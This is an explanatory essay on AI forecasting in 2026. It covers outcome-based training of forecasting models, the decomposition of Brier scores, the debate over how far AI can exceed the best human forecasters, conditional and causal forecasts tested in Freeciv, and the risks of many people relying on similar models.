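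| Comparison | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and untrained people | 15.0% | 23.5% | 8.1% |
| Model after and before training, Brier reward | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Model after and before training, log reward | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

Less bias accounts for about 60% of the model's improvement with either reward. Only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes", and after training the model gave low probabilities much more often. So it partly learned how often such questions resolve "yes", which might not help on questions with a different mix of answers.

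Training improved the model's calibration more than its ability to tell which events would happen. The typical gap between its probabilities and the actual frequencies shrank from 11 percentage points to about 4 with the log reward and 7 with the Brier reward. In pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the model gave the higher probability to the event that happened about 72% of the time before training. Over three repeats of the training, this figure averaged 74% with both rewards.

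Better calibration may also help newer systems less. Murphy found that correcting the full system's probabilities afterwards made no significant difference to its overall score. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that it makes no such correction because current models are already broadly well calibrated. Outcome training would have to improve judgment or research to help such models much.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model's research skills directly by letting it search during outcome training. The model learned from 2,113 Polymarket questions without seeing market prices. After training, its calibration error was 31% lower, and it made 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8. It also answered nearly every question, whereas it had left about a fifth unanswered before training.

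Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their small model beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 to 0.256. But always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both. The questions were hard, because the researchers left out those where the market was nearly certain, and their filters against leakage also blocked some useful pages. Even so, the market price scored 0.189 on the same questions. Hiding the price from the models worsened their scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training the researchers measured.

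### Why forecasting gives slower feedback than mathematics

Training on human text does not limit a model to what people already know. In 2026, AI systems solved several open problems in mathematics. In May, for example, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. De Neufville gives such results as a reason for his change of mind. But a model learning mathematics can practise on problems where a computer checks within minutes whether each attempt is correct. A forecaster may wait months for an outcome, which is then only weak evidence of the forecast's quality. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by only 0.01, and it takes about 340 independent questions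 for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

Developers get around the wait by using past questions. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that most of the work on a bot then leading Metaculus's summer tournament relied on such questions. But the supply is limited, because a model can learn to forecast only from events that its original training text did not cover. Repeating the questions many times doesn't solve the shortage. In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated exposure led it to memorise the outcomes. When a new model has more recent training text, some existing questions also become useless for it, and its developers have to wait for new events.

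## How much room there is above the best human forecasters

Better training and more practice questions can't remove all of a forecaster's error, because some events are uncertain even to someone who knows everything that could be known at the time. Suppose an event has a 70% chance given all that knowledge. The best possible forecast is then 70%, which gets a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. In general, a perfect forecaster averages *p*(1 − *p*) on events with a true probability of *p*, which is 0.25 for coin tosses and about 0.01 for events that are 99% certain.

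Irreducible uncertainty is the part of forecasting error that even the best possible forecaster could not remove. If the best human forecasters are already close to that limit, AI systems that have caught up with them will soon stop improving. If people are still far from it, AI could become much more accurate than anyone has been.

### Why the limit is hard to measure

Statisticians split the Brier score into three parts:

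Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate calibration error and resolution, researchers group forecasts by the stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of events in that group that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and *b*, the share of all events that happened. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), the score of someone who forecasts *b* every time.

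In the town where it rains on 30% of days, the well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain on four days in ten and 10% on the other six has a resolution of 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. Subtracting this from the uncertainty, 0.21, gives the Brier score of 0.15.

The uncertainty term depends on how often it rains, not on how well anyone could predict rain, so despite its name it is not the irreducible part of the score. The lowest possible score is the uncertainty minus the highest resolution anyone could achieve, and nobody can work that out from a forecaster's record. Suppose that half of the "60%" days really have a 90% chance of rain and the other half a 30% chance. Someone with a better barometer could tell them apart and would score 0.114. The first forecaster's record would look the same as if every one of those days had a 60% chance, so perfect calibration doesn't show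 that a forecaster has reached the limit.

Luck aside, a good score shows only that the limit is at least that low. To find the limit itself, researchers would have to replay the same events many times, which they can do in games but not with real events such as elections. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game and see the range of outcomes. If a player won 700 of 1,000 replays from one position, the best expected score for a forecast of that player's victory would be about 0.21.

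### The claim that people are already near it

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Knight Columbia in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are more confident of this if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They expect the irreducible error in forecasting to be high and people to be near it already. They think machines beat people at chess because chess rewards speed, which matters little in most real-world judgments.

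The statistical ties of summer 2026 are consistent with this prediction, since they don't show AI systems outperforming humans. They are equally consistent with AI systems reaching the human level and going on to become much better.

Several of the prediction's terms need defining before anyone can test it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much slack to allow for minor human limitations such as poor calibration. One solution would be to correct both sides' probabilities with a formula fitted to earlier questions, then compare their resolution. If the AI's lead disappeared, it had come only from better calibration. "Simple automated tools" is harder to define. If the term included the best AI forecaster, the prediction would be nearly impossible to refute, because a team of people who could consult that forecaster would seldom do much worse than it.

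*AI and Its Consequences*, a set of published predictions, gives a 60% probability that by the end of November 2026 AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans working without AI. Beating superforecasters would count, and so would a lower Brier score than a respected platform such as Polymarket on representative questions. Nobody had shown a clear win over superforecasters by that date. But Cassi's system had a lower Brier score than the market prices on ForecastBench, so whether the prediction came true depends on how representative those questions are and how strictly one corrects for luck.

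In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated their general thesis and announced a book for 2027. They do not appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 forecasting results.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, in 2010 to individual superforecasters, and in 2020 to teams of superforecasters without software. Each time, better forecasters came along. This history is a good reason to distrust any claim that the current best forecasters can't be beaten, but it doesn't show how much room is left. The group concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example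 and that the room may be small.

The two sides also disagree about what "irreducible" means. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast nuclear war with an asteroid that, in early 2025, seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already set, so better measurements could settle the question. They think more observation would do little to settle whether a nuclear war will happen in the next decade. The AI Futures Project calls this a difference of degree, since an unknown fact about a leader's plans could be decisive too. It also points out that a quarter of Metaculus forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more, so they can't all be at the limit of predictability. Their average might be, though, and the individual errors may have little effect on their scores. If the right answer were 28%, a forecast of 16%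 or 40% would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.014.

Forecasts of AI progress give more direct evidence of room above top forecasters. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better. Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, which it then did. So it was possible to forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did. But most of these questions depend on how fast AI progresses, so anyone who expected fast progress would look good on all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is also about geopolitics, so this evidence may not apply to it.

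### What football and films suggest

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) measured how much prediction markets improve on very simple methods, using more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films.

Their football model starts from the 58% of games that home teams win and adds half the difference between the two teams' winning percentages over their last 16 games. If the home team has won 75% of its games and the visitors 50%, the home team's chance of winning is 58% + 12.5% = 70.5%. The model doesn't use any information about injuries, weather or players.

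The table splits the Brier score for predicting the winner, using the squares of the study's published figures. The uncertainty term is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244 throughout.

| Method | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas betting market | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| Three-number model | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.224 |
| Poll of online workers who felt confident | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.221 |
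| Always 58% for the home team | 0.000 | 0 | 0.244 |

The workers earned three cents per prediction, yet they separated likely from unlikely winners about as well as the market did. Their forecasts were less accurate overall because their probabilities were badly calibrated. The poll covers only one season, though, and small samples inflate both calibration error and resolution.

The study's best-known figure comes from predicting the winning margin. The market's typical error was 13.3 points, and the model's was 0.4 points (3%) larger. Always predicting the same home advantage gave an error of 14.5 points.

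For films, the simple model used the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for its title. Its typical error was 6% larger than that of the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market. If the market expected a film to take $10 million, a typical miss would mean the film actually took $5 million or $19 million, and the model's range was almost the same. Compared with predicting the same takings for every film, the model's reduction in squared error was about 98% as large as the market's.

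Goel and colleagues conclude that extra information brings steeply diminishing returns and that there may be severe limits to prediction. Daniel Reeves, one of those colleagues, applied this to AI in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, July 2026). He thinks most of the things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather, and expects AI forecasters to become only slightly better than the best humans over the next couple of years.

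### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered in August with *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* on Astral Codex Ten, and put the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters. He argues that 3% looks small only because leagues work hard to keep games uncertain, capping salaries and sharing out new players so that teams are evenly matched. Knowing which teams were playing and how good they were reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the market's extra knowledge reduced it by another 0.4, half as much. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.)

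Goel and colleagues had already partly addressed this objection by repeating the test on games between a winning and a losing team, which are less like coin tosses. The model's error was 13.5 points and the two markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2, so the markets' advantage was still small. The film results also count against Alexander's explanation, because nobody designs film releases to be unpredictable.

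His stronger point is that the football figures can't be applied directly to geopolitics. The football markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from saying 50% every time. Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, whose questions are mostly geopolitical, beat the same baseline by 0.13, about three times as much.

But part of that difference has little to do with skill. If 30% of the questions on a site resolve "yes", someone who says 30% every time scores 0.21 and gains 0.04 without reading any of them. The same approach gains only 0.006 in football. We also can't tell from the error the Pros have removed how much more could be removed. Their remaining error of about 0.12 could be almost entirely irreducible, or half of it could be avoidable.

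The room for improvement over the best human forecasters probably varies by question. Alexander suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may depend on facts about AI and economics that a good enough thinker could work out now. There is probably less room in forecasting a close election, because the result may depend on a scandal that hasn't happened yet.

### Three guesses at the limit

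Alexander also tried to estimate the limit, using Metaculus's skill scale. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that this scale sets the model GPT-4o at 0. By Alexander's approximate figures, the best AI forecasters score 30, professionals 35, the best human team (Samotsvety) between 40 and 50, and a perfect record 100. He warns that some of these figures come from rough calculations done partly by AI.

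Each guess assumes that the best possible AI would beat the best humans by a margin similar to an earlier gap in skill. Alexander then imagines a market at 50% on an event that will happen, and estimates the probability the AI would give on average. The last two columns are calculated from his percentages, assuming the AI is well calibrated.

| Gap used for comparison | Guess at the limit | AI's average forecast | Example of such an AI | Its Brier score |
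|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model to prediction market | 56 | 54% | Says 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | Says 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| Human to computer at chess | 85 | 62% | Says 74% or 26% | 0.19 |

A rise from 50% to 54% is larger than it looks, because it is an average that includes the times when good evidence pointed the wrong way. Suppose the AI divides the market's toss-ups into two equal groups and correctly gives one 64% and the other 36%. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group, so the AI's average forecast for them is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% = 54%. Even under the lowest guess, then, the AI correctly moves a typical toss-up by 14 points. Its Brier score would be 0.02 better than the market's 0.25. That improvement is nearly as large as the 0.025 gap between the public and superforecasters in ForecastBench's 2024 survey.

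The assumptions behind the guesses are weak. The first is that AI would beat the best humans by as much as the market beats a simple model, but the study it is based on found that each improvement tends to be smaller than the last.

The second adds another 15 points to Samotsvety's 50, for a limit of 65, because Samotsvety is 15 points above the professionals. The 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which Alexander calls something of an advertisement. One of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic, which would reduce the gap to 5 points and the limit to 45.

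For the third guess, Alexander notes that when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have put humans back ahead. Computers can now give up about 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three. That is about three times the difference between the champion and an average grandmaster, so he allows AI three times the difference between Samotsvety and the professionals. Taken literally, this gives 50 + 3 × 15 = 95 if Samotsvety scores 50, but only 55 if it scores 40. Alexander says "around 85" without showing his calculation. The handicap also measures how badly people calculate in a game with no dice or hidden information, so it doesn't show how predictable politics is.

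These are guesses, as Alexander says. Changing one doubtful input lowers the second and third from 65 and 85 to 45 and 55, and 45 is within the range he gives for a team that already exists. The case for some room above the best humans is much stronger than the case for any particular amount. Satopää and colleagues found noise even in superforecasters' predictions a month before the outcome.

### What a plateau would mean for other skills

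Both sides care about the limit partly because it might matter outside forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will be far easier to control if it can't do much better than people using AI. They chose forecasting and persuasion as examples because many hopes and fears about AI involve them.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls forecasting "a great test case" for whether AI will level off at the human standard. Computers surpassed people long ago in narrow fields such as chess, but forecasting draws on many kinds of reasoning at once. If AI levels off at the human standard in forecasting, Alexander thinks it may also do so in persuasion and research, at least for a time. If it keeps improving, he thinks people should expect the same elsewhere.

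Reeves accepts that forecasting may level off, but he considers it an exception and still expects AI to become far better than humans at most things. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, so no machine will ever beat people at it consistently.

Reeves is right that a large and lasting AI lead would be more informative than a plateau. Such a lead would refute the claim that people are near the limit in forecasting, and would weaken the same claim about other kinds of judgment. A plateau could just mean that world events are hard to predict. It would be little evidence about mathematics or engineering, where the answers exist and someone only has to find them.

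Evidence is also incomplete on Narayanan and Kapoor's companion prediction, which concerns persuading people to act against their own interests. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI was reliably better than expert humans at changing people's views on policy and how much they gave to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity willingly.

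### Telling a plateau from continued progress

In July 2026, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. The best AI systems then scored about 30 on his scale, and models had been gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would reach 41 by July 2027 and 52 by July 2028, just above his highest figure for Samotsvety. They would reach 56 in late 2028 and 85 in 2031. Two years could therefore be enough to show whether AI passes the best humans, but not which of the three guesses is closest.

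If AI forecasts stopped improving, the cause could be a lack of practice questions or new data rather than a limit on how accurate forecasts can be. A better test is to mix a second forecaster's probabilities into the first's. If the mixture is reliably more accurate, the first forecaster was not at the limit. In Bridgewater's 2025 test, adding an AI forecast to busy markets' prices made them more accurate, which is modest evidence that those markets were still below the limit. If systems built on different models and sources began to agree, and no mixture beat the best of them, it would be more likely that they had reached the limit, though they might all be making the same mistake.

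Researchers could also compare forecasts made at different times before an event, because a single average score could hide an improvement at longer range. Astral Codex Ten responds to the point about chaotic weather by noting that meteorologists can predict the weather six days ahead much better than they could in 1990, though they still can't predict it six months ahead. Similarly, AI might have no advantage over people a week before an election but be as accurate three months ahead as people are one month ahead.

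Detecting a small lead over the market takes many questions. On events that the market prices at 50%, an AI that correctly gave probabilities of 64% or 36% would need about 190 independent questions before its lead reached twice the standard error. An AI that correctly gave 74% or 26% would need about 50. A Metaculus Cup has 50 or 60 questions in total, and only some of them have probabilities near 50%.

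The human side would also have to be as strong as possible, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained teams. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says that Metaculus's Pros are not the same as its own superforecasters, who forecast as a team and must answer at least 100 questions on its public site before the company considers them. The company says it has invited the leading AI laboratories to a proper contest and has had no reply.

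## What the answer implies for relying on AI forecasts

In July 2026 Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. Astral Codex Ten reports that FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The figures were unwelcome because Alexander's movement, which worries about the dangers of advanced AI, had recently put its money and energy into getting such a treaty. Alexander had praised these systems and expected other people to be too stubborn to trust them, but he set their forecasts aside and admitted that this looked bad.

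### What to infer from a disagreement

Alexander gave no estimate of his own, so suppose that specialists in arms control give the treaty a 10% chance. If an AI system only averages what people have written, its 1% forecast summarises many opinions, mostly from people who know less than the specialists. A reader who already knows the specialists' estimate should hardly change their mind.

If the system adds evidence of its own, the reader should move towards its forecast, and how far depends on its track record. In Bridgewater's test against busy markets, the most accurate mixture gave the AI system about a third of the weight. With those weights, a 10% forecast from the specialists and a 1% forecast from the system would combine to 7%. If the system were as accurate as the specialists and made different mistakes, equal weights would be reasonable and would give 5.5%.

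The tests on live tournaments and market prices support the second reading for systems that search the news, so a reader needs a good reason to ignore such a system's forecast. Private information is one. A diplomat who knows of secret talks can depart from a forecast of 1%, because the system had no access to that information. Finding the figure depressing is not a good reason for someone who has read only the same public sources.

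The 2.2% from the second system adds less evidence than it seems to. AI forecasters are usually built on the same few leading models, and they search the same internet, so two of them can easily make the same mistake.

### Was it reasonable to set the treaty forecast aside?

Alexander's defence is that forecasters have not proved themselves on this kind of question. He adds that AI experts, including safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have.

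That record mostly covers technical progress and company revenue. A treaty depends on two governments agreeing, which is closer to the diplomatic questions that forecasters regularly answer. The record is still somewhat relevant, because governments might become alarmed sooner if AI advances faster than the forecasters expect. It is a reason to give the 1% less weight, but hardly a reason to ignore it.

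Another problem is that Alexander decided the question was out of range after seeing the answer. The same objection would have applied if the systems had given 40%. A reader can avoid this mistake by deciding beforehand which kinds of question to exclude, and then ignoring the answers to those questions even when they are welcome.

But the figure may matter less to Alexander's movement than it appears to, because donors need to know how much their money would change the chance of a treaty. A forecast of 1% could be correct whether a campaign would double that chance or have no effect on it.

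### What equal accuracy changes

AI forecasts can be useful without being better than the best human ones, because they are much cheaper. Alexander also asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, after some philanthropists started a project to end them. The system gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. None of these forecasts can be checked until 2040.

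Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. For $20,000, a customer could buy 2,500 AI forecasts at $8 each. Few people would hire a team to check a news story about a charity, but many might spend $8. They could also request forecasts for a later deadline, a smaller reduction or twice the budget.

De Neufville thinks most of the value lies in these follow-up questions. A single probability is often of little use to a decision-maker, who also needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it less likely.

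Prediction markets are cheap to consult too, but they cover only questions that interest many traders. Traders also have an incentive to exploit a question's exact wording, which may not match what the reader wants to know.

### "If" is not the same as "because"

Many decisions depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Alexander reports that some models did worse on these than on ordinary questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier test, and that these models seemed partly to misunderstand the concept. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic offer conditional forecasts anyway. The institute was preparing a new test in November 2026.

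The early rounds of ForecastBench don't fill this gap. According to slides from ForecastBench (2025), models gave probabilities for pairs of events, including the chance that both would happen. Dividing the chance of both by the probability of the first event gives a forecast of the second, conditional on the first. But the organisers did not ask people about the pairs. They calculated the human answers by assuming the two events were unrelated, which put the people at a disadvantage.

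Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing between actions. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy will be weak before an election. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 40% of the time if it is strong. A year later, the economy is in trouble 70% of the time if it was weak before the election and 20% of the time if it was strong, whoever won. The correct conditional forecasts are then a 49% chance of trouble after a Democratic win and 29% after a Republican one. The election result has no effect on the economy here, and the forecasts differ only because the Democrats are more likely to win when the economy is already weak.

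A causal forecast has to compare the two parties in the same economy. In this example, the forecast for both parties is 70% if the economy is weak and 20% if it is strong, or 40% overall. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that an AI could extend this method to many background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for a program. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important common cause. Alexander knows of at least one company trying something similar, but he knows of no study of how well it works. In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch directs customers to a separate function for conditions they control, such as how much to fund a project.

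### Testing causal forecasts in a game

Nobody can rerun an election with a different winner, so the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) stops each game at turn 60 and gives the forecaster a report on the rival civilisations' cities, money and technology. To test causal forecasts, it copies the saved game, changes one thing and lets the game continue. One pilot turned a civilisation into a republic, and another gave it 500 extra pieces of gold.

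In both pilots, telling the models about the change brought the forecasts of all nine closer, on average, to what happened in the altered game, with gains of between 0.013 and 0.062. But in a check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.169 on the ordinary questions, 0.165 with an added "if" clause that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the real switch to a republic. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the model did after the switch.

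Lee and colleagues describe their pilots as demonstrations. They scored forecasts against only one continuation of each game, so luck affects the results. They have proposed replaying each position many times but have not yet done so. They also have no useful human baseline yet. Ten people tried 24 questions, and their combined forecasts did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Unlike governments, the game's computer players follow fixed rules. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a separate benchmark based on the same game, warns that good scores on it do not validate policy advice for human societies.

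Randomised trials provide some causal evidence from the real world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 30 superforecasters and 47 experts predicted the results of a trial that measured how much language models help novices with laboratory work. Vivalt's study of economic trials also tested causal forecasts, and GPT-6 Astra estimated the effects well without seeing the results. These studies give some reason for confidence when a policy, unlike a treaty between two superpowers, resembles one that researchers have already tried.

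### Distant events and trends that break

Forecasters build their records mainly on questions that resolve within a year, such as those about elections and wars. Alexander would trust AI forecasters over the average person on how mass immigration will affect Western society over several decades, but is unsure whether they would do better than the smart people a reader already trusts. There are almost no outcomes from such long-range forecasts to test this against.

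More capable models can forecast worse when exponential growth is followed by a fall, a known weakness that gets worse over longer periods. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave nearly 30 models the first part of a series of numbers and asked for a range of likely later values. In one test, the numbers came from a simulated epidemic that grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped it. Models that did better on general benchmarks tended to make worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the series grew in a straight line before a similar fall, the more capable models tended to do better (+0.61).

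The stronger models detected the exponential growth better and raised the upper end of their forecast ranges to follow it. This improved their forecasts in the short run but made them worse once the growth stopped. The same pattern appeared in 1,339 American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, where more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

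Claude Opus 4.6 made an extreme error of this kind with Brazilian prices from the late 1980s. Its written reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform could stop the inflation, but its forecast followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

Good results on yes-or-no questions can hide poor estimates of quantities. In Freeciv, more capable models gave better yes-or-no forecasts but worse long-range estimates of quantities such as a civilisation's wealth. ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions, so a system could rank highly there and still be poor at predicting how bad an epidemic might get.

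These models had no search tool, and in the main tests they were given numbers without being told what the numbers measured. Naming the country and start date removed the problem for Covid-19, but naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. A full forecasting system might avoid some of these mistakes by looking up how earlier epidemics ended, but its makers would have to test it on ranges to find out.

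### Forecasts of AI itself

On AI progress, forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and expected growth to slow. They gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026, one of many low estimates. According to Todd, the median date for such a result in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054, but AI seems to have achieved it in September 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040.

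Forecasts over a few months were also too low. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

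Todd, whose own estimates were also too low, says he set them halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. A reader could correct for this kind of error by expecting what AI can do and how much its makers earn to grow faster than forecasters say. The same correction would be wrong for GDP and employment, because most forecasters rightly expected AI to have little effect on them by now. Past underestimates of AI progress are also a weaker reason to doubt a forecast about laws or treaties.

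### Checking a forecaster that is better than its judges

If AI forecasters become better than the experts who review them, the experts' approval will stop being a useful test. Suppose a system gives each of 100 events a 90% chance and the reviewers think each has a 60% chance. They will judge the system overconfident, even if 90 of the events later happen. A developer who trained the system to win their approval would make its forecasts worse. This problem will be smaller in geopolitics if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI cannot meaningfully outperform trained people there.

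Outcomes are a better test, but they arrive late, and a single outcome often provides little evidence. If a reader thinks the treaty's true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, and the deadline passes without a treaty, the reader should be only 52% confident that 1% was right. Fifty similar but unrelated questions would provide much more evidence, because if every event had a 10% chance, there would be only one chance in 200 that none of them happened. This test isn't available for treaties, because there aren't fifty similar ones to forecast.

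Consistency tests can find some errors at once. Suppose a system gives a 20% chance of a treaty by 2028 and, in answer to a separate question, a 10% chance of one by 2030. Any treaty signed by 2028 is also signed by 2030, so at least one answer must be wrong. Changing both to 15% would improve the total Brier score whatever happened:

| Outcome | Total squared error with 20% and 10% | With 15% and 15% |
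|---|---|---|
| No treaty by 2030 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Treaty by 2028 | 1.450 | 1.445 |
| Treaty after 2028 but by 2030 | 0.850 | 0.745 |

Language models that contradict themselves less also tend to forecast better. The correlation with accuracy is above 0.9 for some consistency tests, including one on conditional probabilities, but much weaker for others. Lee and colleagues suggest using such tests on causal forecasts in Freeciv. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a system that gave a 1% chance for both an earlier and a later date would pass and could still be badly wrong. Developers could also train a system to contradict itself less without improving its judgment.

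A reader who already has a good human forecast needs to know whether the AI improves on it. Because a system can score well by copying a market price, Paleka and colleagues propose giving systems the price openly and measuring how much they improve on it. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) describes a method for estimating this improvement from past forecasts, with a warning that past accuracy does not guarantee future reliability. Alexander suggests that when AI forecasters disagree, people should trust the one that wins money from the others on prediction markets. This would work for questions that resolve soon, but traders on a question about 2040 would have to wait until then to learn who was right.

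### When everybody consults similar models

Consulting the same AI can make each person's forecast more accurate but the crowd's average less accurate. Suppose 100 people forecast a quantity, their errors are independent, and each has a typical squared error of 1. The average of their forecasts has a squared error of about 0.01. Now suppose they all move halfway towards the answer of an equally accurate AI whose error is independent of theirs. Each person's squared error falls to about 0.5, but the crowd's rises to about 0.25, because every forecast now includes half of the AI's error and averaging doesn't remove it.

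The damage from AI advice depends on how independent people were beforehand. If their errors were already correlated at 0.5, the advice would reduce the crowd's squared error from about 0.51 to 0.38, provided the AI made different mistakes. So AI advice could help a crowd whose members read the same newspapers but harm one whose members know different things.

Using models from several companies gives only partial protection. Merrill and colleagues tested models from seven providers, and the models still did poorly on growth that stops when any one provider was left out. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* is an older study in which two OpenAI models and xAI's Grok predicted economic and policy outcomes for 2025 under either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. All three predicted better outcomes under Harris, and Grok had the largest gap. This shows that the models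 leaned the same way, but nobody can check the Harris forecasts to see whether they were wrong. Both studies tested only models, so they do not show that human opinion has already become less varied.

Top human forecasters already use AI, and AI systems trade on prediction markets, so the human forecasts that AI is measured against increasingly reflect AI forecasts. This influence could also grow through training. If a news story reports an AI's 1% forecast and commentators repeat it, a later model may be trained on dozens of articles that all rely on that forecast and count them as separate opinions. Training on outcomes can correct this for common events, where errors soon show up, but it helps much less with rare ones such as the treaty.

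### Should people stay involved?

Harford gives reasons to keep people involved in forecasting even if AI were more accurate. Someone who asks a chatbot to write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting one, and a minister who asks only for a probability similarly misses the thinking behind a forecast. Scenario planning brings experts and decision-makers together to think through several possible futures. Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes also found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

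Harford also worries about power, because a forecast can change what it predicts. If donors believed the 1% forecast and stopped funding the treaty campaign, the treaty would become less likely, and the forecast would look right even if it had been unreasonable. The few very powerful companies that control the leading models could influence events this way without anyone being able to prove it.

Good Judgment argues that combining superforecasters with AI makes forecasts more accurate. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the argument of the company's representative Warren Hatch that machines rely on the past, so people can still help when data are scarce and conditions are changing. The results on epidemics and inflation support him to some extent. But human superforecasters also underestimated AI progress, so people do not reliably notice when the past has become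 a poor guide.

The company's point about choosing the right question is stronger. The superforecaster who answered Alexander's question about colds noticed that it could mean either fewer people catching colds or fewer colds in total. An accurate answer to the wrong question could still lead to a bad decision. AI can help with the wording too, and Alexander suggests asking chatbots to rewrite a badly formed question before they answer it.

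De Neufville argues for less human involvement. He cites the speed of AI research and points out that people share the main faults of AI forecasters. He thinks the open question is how much human supervision these systems still need. He works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, while Good Judgment sells human ones, so both sides have a commercial interest in the answer.

A person who adjusts an AI forecast improves it only if they know something the system has missed. ForecastBench's models made market prices less accurate by adjusting them, and people could do the same to a good AI forecast. An organisation can check whether its edits help by recording the AI's original figure alongside the edited one and scoring both. If the originals do better over a few hundred questions, the organisation should stop editing them.

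That would not answer Harford, whose reasons do not depend on who is more accurate. Officials could write down their own forecasts and reasons before looking at the AI's. They would still do some of the thinking, and the organisation would have human opinions that the model had not influenced.
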